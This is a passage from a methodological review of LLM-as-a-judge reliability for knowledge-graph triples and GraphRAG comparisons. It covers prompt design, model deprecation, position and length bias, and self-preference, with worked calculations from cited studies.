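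Adding worked examples to the prompt has had mixed effects. In Regino and colleagues' study of shopping triples, one small model that had performed poorly did much better with examples, but in FactCheck they made GPT-4o mini reject even more true triples. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that neither examples nor instructions to reason step by step made their judges more consistent or brought them closer to the human labels.

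There is less evidence on whether the reason should come before or after the verdict. A model writes from left to right, so a reason that follows the verdict can't affect it. Dimino and colleagues put the verdict first because they worry that long reasoning misleads judges, but they didn't test the opposite order. Qwen3-32B can reason privately before it writes its answer, and they don't say whether they turned this off. If it was on, the verdict came first only in the part of the reply that they recorded. On MT-Bench's mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first worked out its own solution. This suggests that reasoning first helps when the judge has to calculate something, which it rarely does when checking a triple against one sentence.

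### When the model itself changes

OpenAI released GPT-4 as a series of dated snapshots, and a short name such as "gpt-4" is an alias for one of them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, "gpt-4" stood for gpt-4-0613, the snapshot from June 2023. Boylan and colleagues and Allen and Groth checked triples with a later snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview, which didn't yet exist when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench. The agreement with humans reported on MT-Bench was therefore measured on a different version of GPT-4.

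OpenAI's models also disappear from its API, the service through which programs send requests:

| Model | Used as a judge by | Shutdown date in the API |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0125-preview | Boylan and colleagues; Allen and Groth | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Pan and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, last snapshots | Baser and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | Shami and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
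| GPT-4.1 | Zhang and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI scheduled gpt-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and its November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January 2027 shutdowns only three months ahead. The ChatGPT app follows a different timetable. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but left it in the API, so a paper that mentions only "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4" may not give enough detail to identify the judge.

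Researchers can no longer repeat the KGValidator tests with the same GPT-4 on OpenAI's standard API. They can still reanalyse any saved verdicts. They can also run the same triples through a newer model, but a different result might reflect the new model rather than a flaw in the original study. They can repeat the GPT-4o mini tests in FactCheck until mid-January. Open models such as Qwen3-32B don't have this problem, because researchers can keep a copy and run it themselves.

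A new model version seems to change verdicts more on some tasks than on others. Subasic and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the same 400 examples. The kappa between the two models was 0.82 on tasks with fairly objective answers, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. Subasic and colleagues take the low agreement on summaries to mean that both models struggle with them, but GPT-5.1 might just be better at judging them.

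Dimino and colleagues' own results show how a change of judge might alter a conclusion. They have published scores for their three extraction methods from Qwen3-32B and, separately, from three other models:

| Comparison with one-pass extraction | Qwen3-32B | Three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage when a second model tidies the triples | −0.2 points | +7.5 points |
| Faithfulness when the extractor revises its own output | −3.9 points | −0.3 points |

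With Qwen3-32B as the judge, tidying did not improve coverage, and revision noticeably lowered faithfulness. The other judges' scores support neither conclusion. The two sets of scores may differ in more than the judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's effect. One-pass extraction had the highest faithfulness score in both sets.

OpenAI recommends that users switching models send representative requests to both the old and the new model and compare the outputs. For a judge of triples, this shows how many verdicts will change and allows a fair comparison between last year's scores and this year's. If GPT-4 accepted 92% of a graph's triples last year and its successor accepts 88% this year, the graph may have got worse or the new judge may be stricter. The only way to tell is to run both models on the same triples, which is impossible once the old model is shut down. Triples with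 human labels remain usable after the shutdown, and they can also show whether the new judge's changed verdicts are improvements.

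## Position and length bias in side-by-side comparisons

When a judge compares two candidates, their order can also change its verdict. Suppose it prefers (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, ice hockey) when that triple comes first, but (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, football) when that one comes first. If the order alone caused the change, the judge has position bias. One swap can't establish this, because the judge might have changed its verdict even if it had seen the same prompt twice.

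### Telling order from chance

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses three measures to separate position bias from random variation. Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs of the same prompt that give the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in both orders. Preference fairness shows which position benefits when swapping the order changes the winner. It ranges from −1, if the first candidate always wins, to 1, if the second always does, and is 0 for a judge that favours neither position.

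Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. In 80 of them the same candidate wins both times, in 15 the first-placed candidate wins both times, and in 5 the second-placed one does. Position consistency is 0.80. To calculate preference fairness, Shi and colleagues multiply the 15 and the 5 by their shares of the 20 inconsistent pairs, subtract one result from the other and rescale. This looks elaborate, but it simplifies. If the first position wins f of the n pairs and the second wins s, then:

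$$\frac{1}{n}\left(s \times \frac{s}{s+f} - f \times \frac{f}{s+f}\right) = \frac{s-f}{n}$$

In the example, preference fairness is (5 − 15) / 100, or −0.10. A judge whose inconsistent pairs split evenly between the two positions scores a perfect 0 no matter how many there are, so preference fairness means little without position consistency.

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges in over 150,000 judgements. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 kinds of task in MT-Bench and in DevBench, a benchmark for software development. Each answer faced one from a fixed opponent, which was the chatbot Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. These are some of the MT-Bench results:

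| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because with three runs and two possible verdicts, a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75. GPT-4's score of 0.97 implies that two identical runs would disagree on about 6% of prompts. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 18% of pairs, so most of those changes were due to order.

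GPT-4o shows the clearest position bias. It almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt, but swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs. It chose the first position both times in about 18% of pairs and the second in about 6%. For Claude 3 Haiku, swapping the order changed the winner in 43% of pairs, but about 22% of verdicts would have changed between identical runs, so chance could explain roughly half of those changes.

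Position bias also varied by task. GPT-4 had almost no preference on MT-Bench but favoured the first answer on DevBench, with a fairness score of −0.13. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for the second answer was mild on MT-Bench but extreme on DevBench, where it picked the second answer in both orders for about three-quarters of the pairs. A correction for position bias based on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

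### Why close candidates are the hardest

Shi and colleagues found that position bias grows as the two candidates get closer in quality. This makes sense, because a judge that detects little difference between two answers has little besides their order to base its choice on.

Their evidence is partly circular, though. They measure the quality gap by how far a candidate's win rate is from 50%, and they count an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. A judge that is inconsistent on 60% of pairs can only produce win rates between 30% and 70%, so its inconsistency makes the candidates look close.

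An older test avoids this problem because its candidates were close by design. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, and then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders:

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
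| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three, but it still gave different results on 28 of the 80 questions. Its 65% consistency rate is well below the 82% that Shi and colleagues measured on more varied answers. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but much of the gap is probably due to how similar the answers to the 80 questions were. Zheng and colleagues note that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

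Two candidates can have similar wording but differ greatly in quality. The football and ice hockey triples differ only in the name of the sport, but one is true and the other false, so a judge with accurate information about the team should pick the same one in either order. Two long answers that one model wrote from much the same material are harder to judge, and comparisons of GraphRAG systems consist mostly of such pairs.

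### From ChatGPT to GPT-5.4

Position bias can decide which model seems better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B. They could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order of the answers. The judge was ChatGPT, although people often cite this result against GPT-4.

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tends to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second. Both tendencies vary between studies. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, strongly favoured the first answer in Zheng and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 had almost no position preference on MT-Bench in Shi and colleagues' study.

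Newer judges don't always have less position bias. Norman and colleagues showed judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 for GPT-4o, 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased, at 19.2 points, so its favoured position won about 69% of the time.

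If there are no ties, this distance is half the size of preference fairness, so Shi and colleagues' −0.12 for GPT-4o corresponds to 6 points. The two studies therefore roughly agree about GPT-4o. A judge that often changes its verdict but favours neither position overall would score close to 0 on both measures, so neither would reveal its inconsistency.

Position bias can be much worse in small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B.

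### Longer answers

Length bias is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its extra content justifies. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information and put the reworded list before the original, so that every item appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2.

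That is a good result for GPT-4, but repeating an entire list is an obvious kind of padding. A judge could detect it and still rate an answer higher when it has an extra sentence that adds no information.

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias has become small. Across the 21 judges they tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was never above 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers often contain more, and even a fair judge would probably prefer them slightly. A correlation over a whole benchmark also mixes long answers that are better with long answers that are merely padded, so it is weaker evidence than a test that changes the length and keeps the content the same.

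### How side-by-side judging came to graphs

Researchers usually build a GraphRAG system on each graph, or several systems on the same documents, and have the judge compare the systems' answers rather than whole graphs, which would be far too long to read. Many of the questions are broad, such as "What are the main themes of the dataset?", an example from Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED*, a set of tools for testing such systems. Nobody has a list of correct answers to such a question, so an obvious alternative is to have the judge pick the better of two answers.

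Zeng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, describe the usual procedure. The judge compares two answers on qualities such as comprehensiveness, diversity, directness and "empowerment" (how well the answer helps the reader understand the subject), then names an overall winner. In the studies they criticise, one system's answers always came first and the judge couldn't declare a tie.

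Forcing a judge to choose between two answers can produce a winner without much evidence that one is better. Yagubyan had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare pairs of good answers and also score each answer separately. The average scores for the two sides differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1 mini, but both judges picked a winner on most questions.

### LightRAG against itself

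Zeng and colleagues tested the usual procedure with GPT-4o mini as the judge. GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers, so any bias towards its own output applied to both sides. The main systems were LightRAG and NaiveRAG. LightRAG looks up a question's keywords in a graph and retrieves the matching entities, relations and their neighbours. NaiveRAG retrieves passages of text without a graph. The documents came from university textbooks.

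They first ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and compared the two sets of answers. Neither set should have had a clear advantage, but the answers that came first won far more often, with win rates differing by more than 30 percentage points. In a later check, the usual procedure gave one set of LightRAG's answers a 90% win rate and the other 10%, a gap that would look like a breakthrough if the winning answers had come from a new system.

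To test for length bias, Zeng and colleagues again compared LightRAG with itself but corrected for position. The answers averaged about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Answers that were only 25 tokens longer led by more than 50 percentage points, such as 76% to 24%. Zeng and colleagues call this a bias because the core content was similar, but some of the lead may have been deserved, since 25 tokens can hold an extra fact. They also found that adding meaningless tokens could help an answer win, which would be pure bias, but they don't report how often this happened.

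Even with both corrections, one round of judging wasn't enough for a reliable result. Over five rounds on the same questions about agriculture, FastGraphRAG, another graph-based system, beat NaiveRAG in the first and third, lost in the second and fourth, and tied in the fifth.

LightRAG beat NaiveRAG 72% to 28% under the usual procedure, but NaiveRAG came out slightly ahead under the corrected one. Zeng and colleagues attribute LightRAG's original lead to its answers being longer and always appearing first in the prompt.

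These biases probably mattered a great deal, but the corrected procedure also used new questions about specific parts of the documents, replaced diversity with relevance as a criterion, asked for scores instead of a winner, and allowed ties. Some of those changes could also have favoured NaiveRAG. The comparison of LightRAG with itself is clearer evidence of position bias, because both sets of answers came from the same system.

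The new win rates also make LightRAG look weaker than it was, because ties don't count as wins. Its developers had reported that it beat NaiveRAG on 66.7% of the agriculture questions, while Zeng and colleagues found 39.1%. But more than 20% of the new comparisons usually ended in ties. If 20% of the agriculture comparisons were ties, NaiveRAG won about 41%, so the two systems were practically level.

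Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, also found order effects when an unnamed judge compared summaries from ordinary retrieval with summaries from two kinds of graph search. Local search retrieves particular entities and what surrounds them, while global search retrieves summaries of whole regions of the graph. In the comparisons between ordinary retrieval and local search, changing the order of the summaries substantially changed the results and sometimes reversed the winner.

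The comparison with global search was more stable. In both orders, the judge preferred ordinary retrieval for comprehensiveness and global search for diversity. Pairwise results can therefore still be useful despite order effects, and a result that holds in both orders deserves more trust.

### Swapping the order: a worked example

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and treat a reversal as a tie.

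Suppose a judge compares answers from systems A and B on 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It prefers A's answer both times on 25 questions and B's both times on 35. On the other 40, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| Procedure | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate, with a tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |
| B always first | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25% |
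| Both orders, reversals as ties | 25 | 35 | 40 | 45% |

The judge prefers B's answers more often when the order doesn't decide the verdict, but A seems to win easily if its answers are always shown first. B comes out slightly ahead when verdicts that reverse with the order are counted as ties.

Judging each pair only once, in random order, would halve the number of prompts. In this example, A's win rate would still average 45%, but it would vary from about 39% to 51% depending on which answers came first. The variation would be small with thousands of questions, so Zheng and colleagues recommend random order only for large tests.

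Treating reversals as ties doesn't show why the judge was inconsistent. The two answers to each of those 40 questions might be equally good, or one might contain an error that the judge missed. Swapping also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes in both orders. If it picks A's answers because they are longer, it will probably pick them in either order, and they will be counted as wins for A.

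Consistency across answer orders is a poor measure of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three worked examples to the prompt, but they warn that its verdicts may not have become more accurate. The longer prompts also cost four times as much. In *FiRE* (2026), which compares translations, judges changed more than 30% of their verdicts on average when the order was swapped. The judges agreed less with people on hard pairs than on easy ones, and order effects alone didn't explain the difference.

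### Matching lengths and repeating trials

To correct for length, Zeng and colleagues prompted the system with the shorter answer to write a new one of a target length. If the two answers still differed by more than 10 words after several attempts, a model added words without changing the meaning. They discarded the 15% of pairs for which this also failed.

Requiring answers of similar length reduces the effect of length on the comparison, but the judge no longer evaluates the answers that users would get. A system that normally gives short, direct answers has to write longer ones, which may raise or lower its win rate. The pairs discarded because their lengths still differ may also be unusual. For example, a system that has retrieved little may have nothing to add. An alternative would be to leave the answers unchanged and report whether the win rate differs among pairs of similar length.

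To deal with random variation, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt twice in each order and repeated the whole comparison 25 times. This requires 100 prompts per question, compared with one in the usual procedure. With 150 questions, comparing one pair of systems takes about 15,000 prompts.

Fewer repeats may be enough. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and found that a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority over all 50 with an average probability of 95%. The least stable questions needed 15 runs. Yagubyan randomized the order of the options in each run, so differences between runs reflected position bias as well as chance.

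Repeating the judging does not correct for the choice of questions. If the 150 questions happen to suit one system, that system will keep winning after 25 rounds, and the results will look more certain than they are. The average gaps that Zeng and colleagues found between systems were all below 8 points, except for the leads of FastGraphRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG over LightRAG. A different set of 150 questions could easily move a gap by several points, so the order of the closer systems is uncertain.

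Microsoft's procedure is cheaper but corrects for fewer biases. In *BenchmarkQED*, GPT-4.1 compared answers to 200 questions on four qualities, with six trials each, making 4,800 judgements per pair of systems. The tool balances the order of the answers and counts a tie as half a win. Microsoft reports that its LazyGraphRAG system won all 96 comparisons with rivals that used the same model to write their answers, and that 95 of the wins were statistically significant. Position bias is therefore unlikely to explain the wins, but length bias could have contributed, because Microsoft describes no step that matches the lengths of the answers.

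### Why a high win rate is weak evidence about the graph

Even a perfectly fair comparison of answers tests much more than the graph. The criteria of comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment don't measure truth, so an answer built on false triples can win if it covers more. A false triple may even help by adding another point to the answer.

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows that a score may depend little on the relevant fact. The question was which school Harry Potter attended. One answer opened by naming Hogwarts, while the other began with the school's educational framework and went on to its four houses, Harry's friends and Quidditch. With the corrected procedure, GPT-4o mini gave the first answer a total of 15.25 and the second 19.75, and even rated the second as more direct. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure works, because the second answer is richer.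 But one triple, (Harry Potter, attended, Hogwarts), is enough to answer the question, and both answers contain that fact, so the difference in their scores is not evidence about whether either graph contains it.

How a system searches its graph can matter as much as what the graph contains. Han and colleagues ran local and global search on the same kind of graph and tested them on questions with known answers, using Llama 3.1 8B to write the replies. Some questions had no answer in the documents, so the correct response was to say that the information was insufficient. The system gave that response 80% of the time with local search and 19% with global search. These figures would lead to opposite conclusions about the graph's quality if they were used to measure it.

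A better test changes only the graph. Han and colleagues built one graph with GPT-4o and another with GPT-4o mini, and used the same search method for both. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, accuracy was 75.1% with GPT-4o's graph and 71.2% with GPT-4o mini's. When the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote them, accuracy was 68.7% and 69.0%, respectively. Even in this controlled test, whether one graph seemed better depended on the model that used it.

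Checking the graph directly can reveal problems that a win rate doesn't show. Han and colleagues looked for the correct answers among the entities in graphs built from two sets of questions and documents, and found only about 66% of them in each. This check clearly measures missing coverage without needing a judge to compare answers.

### When one prompt contains many triples

Judging triples one at a time avoids position bias between candidates, but researchers often put many triples in a single prompt to save money, and the order of the triples could then affect the judgments. For example, a judge might be more likely to accept a triple after accepting ten correct ones in a row, or it might judge triples near the end of a long list less accurately.

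None of the graph studies described so far reports a test of this. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who asked four judges to pick the best of three chatbot answers and rotated the answers through all three positions. GPT-4o picked the same answer every time in 68% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 34%. These figures are lower than the same judges' figures for pairs, partly because a judge had to make the same choice three times, rather than twice, to count as consistent.

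Position bias may also depend on how the judge ranks a list of answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most bias when judges ranked the list directly and the least when they did some intermediate reasoning first.

These results may not carry over to triples, because a judge picks the best answer from a list but gives each triple in a batch its own verdict, and all of the triples can be correct. A small experiment could test this directly. A researcher could have GPT-4 judge 200 triples in batches of 20, run the same batches again, and then run them with the triples shuffled within each batch. If 2% of verdicts changed on the repeat and 7% changed after shuffling, order would account for about 5 percentage points. Since each batch would still contain the same triples, the difference couldn't come from which triples were judged together.

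## Self-preference: when the judge rates its own output

Shuffling the order of the candidates doesn't help if the judge favours the ones it wrote itself. Suppose GPT-4 extracts a graph from a season of match reports, and GPT-4 then accepts 95% of the triples. Using one model for both jobs is convenient, and Pan and colleagues did so with GPT-5 on their network manuals. But the 95% could have several explanations:

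| Explanation | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved preference | GPT-4's triples really are good | People who don't know the source rate them highly too |
| Self-preference | GPT-4 favours its own output beyond what the quality warrants | GPT-4 accepts its own wrong triples more often than equally wrong ones from elsewhere |
| Family preference | GPT-4 shows the same favour to models from OpenAI | GPT-4 rates GPT-4o mini's triples higher than other developers' judges do |
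| Reaction to a label | The prompt names the author, and the name changes the verdict | Change the name and leave the triples alone |
| Shared errors | Extractor and judge make the same mistake | GPT-4 also accepts the mistake when another extractor makes it |

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a judge's favour for its own answers and its reaction to a well-known model's name as separate biases. Deleting the name from the prompt removes the second bias, but the judge may still favour its own wording.

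### Separating favour from quality

How often a judge picks its own output says little by itself, because the output may deserve it. A better measure compares the judge with people:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

Suppose GPT-4 and a rival extractor each produce one triple from each of 400 passages. People prefer GPT-4's triple for 300 passages and the rival's for 100. As the judge, GPT-4 agrees with people on 270 of the 300 passages (90%) where they prefer its triple, but on only 70 of the 100 (70%) where they prefer the rival's, a bias of 20 percentage points toward its own output. Its overall win rate would not show this bias, because it picks its own triple 300 times in total (270 + 30), as often as people do.

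Those 20 points could still reflect a preference for a certain style. If GPT-4 writes long relation names and also rates them higher, any other judge that rates them higher will show the same gap. It therefore helps to have judges from other developers compare the same triples.

Single-item verdicts need a slightly different measure. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) divide the share of a judge's own wrong items that it accepts by the share of unrelated models' wrong items that it accepts. If GPT-4 accepts 30% of the wrong triples it extracted and 15% of the wrong ones from unrelated extractors, the ratio is 2. A judge that is equally lenient to both has a ratio of 1.

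### From MT-Bench to questions with known answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in the MT-Bench data. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited for a conclusion.

Two papers from 2024 proposed causes of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied news summaries and found that the better a model could recognise its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested familiarity as the cause instead, because their judges favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that the judge could easily predict. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so it would benefit even if the judge couldn't recognise it.

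Neither idea matters much if the preference is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful bias, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had trouble answering. For tasks with no right answer, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three outside models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the standard of quality. This is cheaper than human labels, but any preference the three models share will count as quality.

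A judge may choose its own wrong answer over the right one because it can't tell which is right, not because it favours its own output. If it guesses, it will choose its own answer half of the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

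Rerunning four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, eliminated about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Some models still had a clear bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better answer, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers.

The reruns included GPT-4 as a judge of the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. When GPT-4 had written the worse of two summaries, it chose that summary 49% of the time on one collection and 47% on the other. But it chose other models' worse summaries 67% and 70% of the time, so no self-preference remained.

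This is the most direct evidence on GPT-4, and it does not support the common claim that GPT-4 favours its own writing. It also does not establish that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because the replacement summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose inferior summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. In addition, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and only 59 and 104 of them were GPT-4's.

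### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. An answer won only if the model chose it both times.

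To allow for a judge's ordinary preferences, they subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, none of which came from OpenAI, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither.

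The method has some weaknesses. Llama 3.2 3B's bias was close to zero, but it so rarely chose the same answer in both orders that its choices depended almost entirely on position. Some of the answers labelled "equal" were probably unequal, because when three experts grouped answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, although these pairs were deliberately difficult. The results by type of task are unreliable. For the same task, one table gives Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking a bias of 86 points and another gives 34, both far above its overall bias of 12.

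Self-preference can also be negative in OpenAI's models. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 difficult prompts. GPT-4o gave its own answers a win rate of 26%, compared with an average of 42% from all the judges, while GLM-4-Flash gave its own 34%, compared with an average of 18%. Both gaps are 16 percentage points, although in relative terms GPT-4o's rating was 38% lower and GLM-4-Flash's 90% higher. Without human labels, this comparison measures disagreement with other judges, which could themselves be wrong.

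### Family preference

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. The study used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open families, and no judge saw its own answers. The judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgements.

The obvious calculation is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had almost none. But this mostly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead took one family's answers at a time and compared the support they received from different judges:

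| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) All four families benefited. Yi's preference was as large as Qwen's, although the obvious calculation didn't show it. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect.

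The study also supports the idea that judges prefer familiar text. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own model family as to text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a judge may find good text easier to predict and also rate it higher for its quality.

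### What a label does

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. Each element was a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style, so the selections differed only in which elements they contained. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

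After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of only 0.003 points. This excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18, but a version of the analysis that let the effect vary between judges found no significant self-preference. Before adjustment, GPT-5.5 appeared to favor its own selections strongly, giving them an average of 5.78, compared with 4.92 for other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had an even larger gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

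Authorship labels had a much clearer effect. The researchers matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one as the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label, regardless of its actual source. GPT-5.5 scored selections 0.34 points lower when they were labelled as another model's and hardly changed its scores when they were labelled as its own.

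Familiarity can't explain this, because the selections stayed the same. The effect also appeared when the judges reviewed research proposals, though less uniformly. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Researchers who check triples usually ask for yes-or-no verdicts, the format Pombal and colleagues studied. They had 12 models answer requests and then judge whether each answer met specific criteria. A program could determine the correct verdict for two of the collections of requests, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has simple instructions, such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test.

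On IFEval, the ratio of wrongly accepted items ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and was significantly above 1 for only two judges. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was significantly above 1 for most judges and reached 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also wrongly accepted failures by gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models.

A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it sounds. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it made few mistakes of any kind. It would have a ratio of 20 even if it accepted only 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures. GPT-5's failures were probably also harder to spot, because it was one of the best programmers. When Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers by difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and fell to 0 in the easiest.

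That check doesn't separate favouritism from shared errors. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when it writes a program, it may misunderstand it again when it judges the program. Pombal and colleagues found that nine open models were more lenient to code they identified as their own (an average ratio of 1.88) than to code of their own that they didn't recognise (0.72). But the code a model recognises may also contain its typical mistakes.

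The third collection, HealthBench, consists of medical conversations without certain right answers, so the judges' scores were compared with a majority vote of five large models. Relative to that vote and to how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11. GPT-5 was already eight points ahead of the next model, so its bonus wouldn't have changed which model ranked first, but it could easily have reordered models with closer scores.

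### From chatbot answers to triples

A triple has very little style. If GPT-4 and another extractor both write (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, football), a judge that isn't told which one wrote it gets the same prompt either way and can't favour GPT-4's copy. Self-preference could only come from differences in content, such as the relation names an extractor uses or the facts it extracts from a passage.

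When models selected story elements in Chae and colleagues' study, a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, yet the blind judges showed no clear preference for their own selections. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) studied answers taken from a passage, which are closer to triples than essays are, and found little or no self-preference. However, under its strictest definition, self-preference occurred only when a model accepted its own answer and every other judge rejected it, which would miss any error that even one other judge shared.

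Shared errors are probably the larger problem for triples. Suppose GPT-4 extracts 1,000 triples and 90 are wrong. A judge with 80% specificity whose mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4's would catch 72 of them. But if GPT-4 got half of the 90 wrong because it misreads a certain phrase, it may misread the phrase again as the judge. It would accept all 45 of those and catch 80% of the rest, or 36. Its specificity would be 40%, even if it didn't favour its own output.

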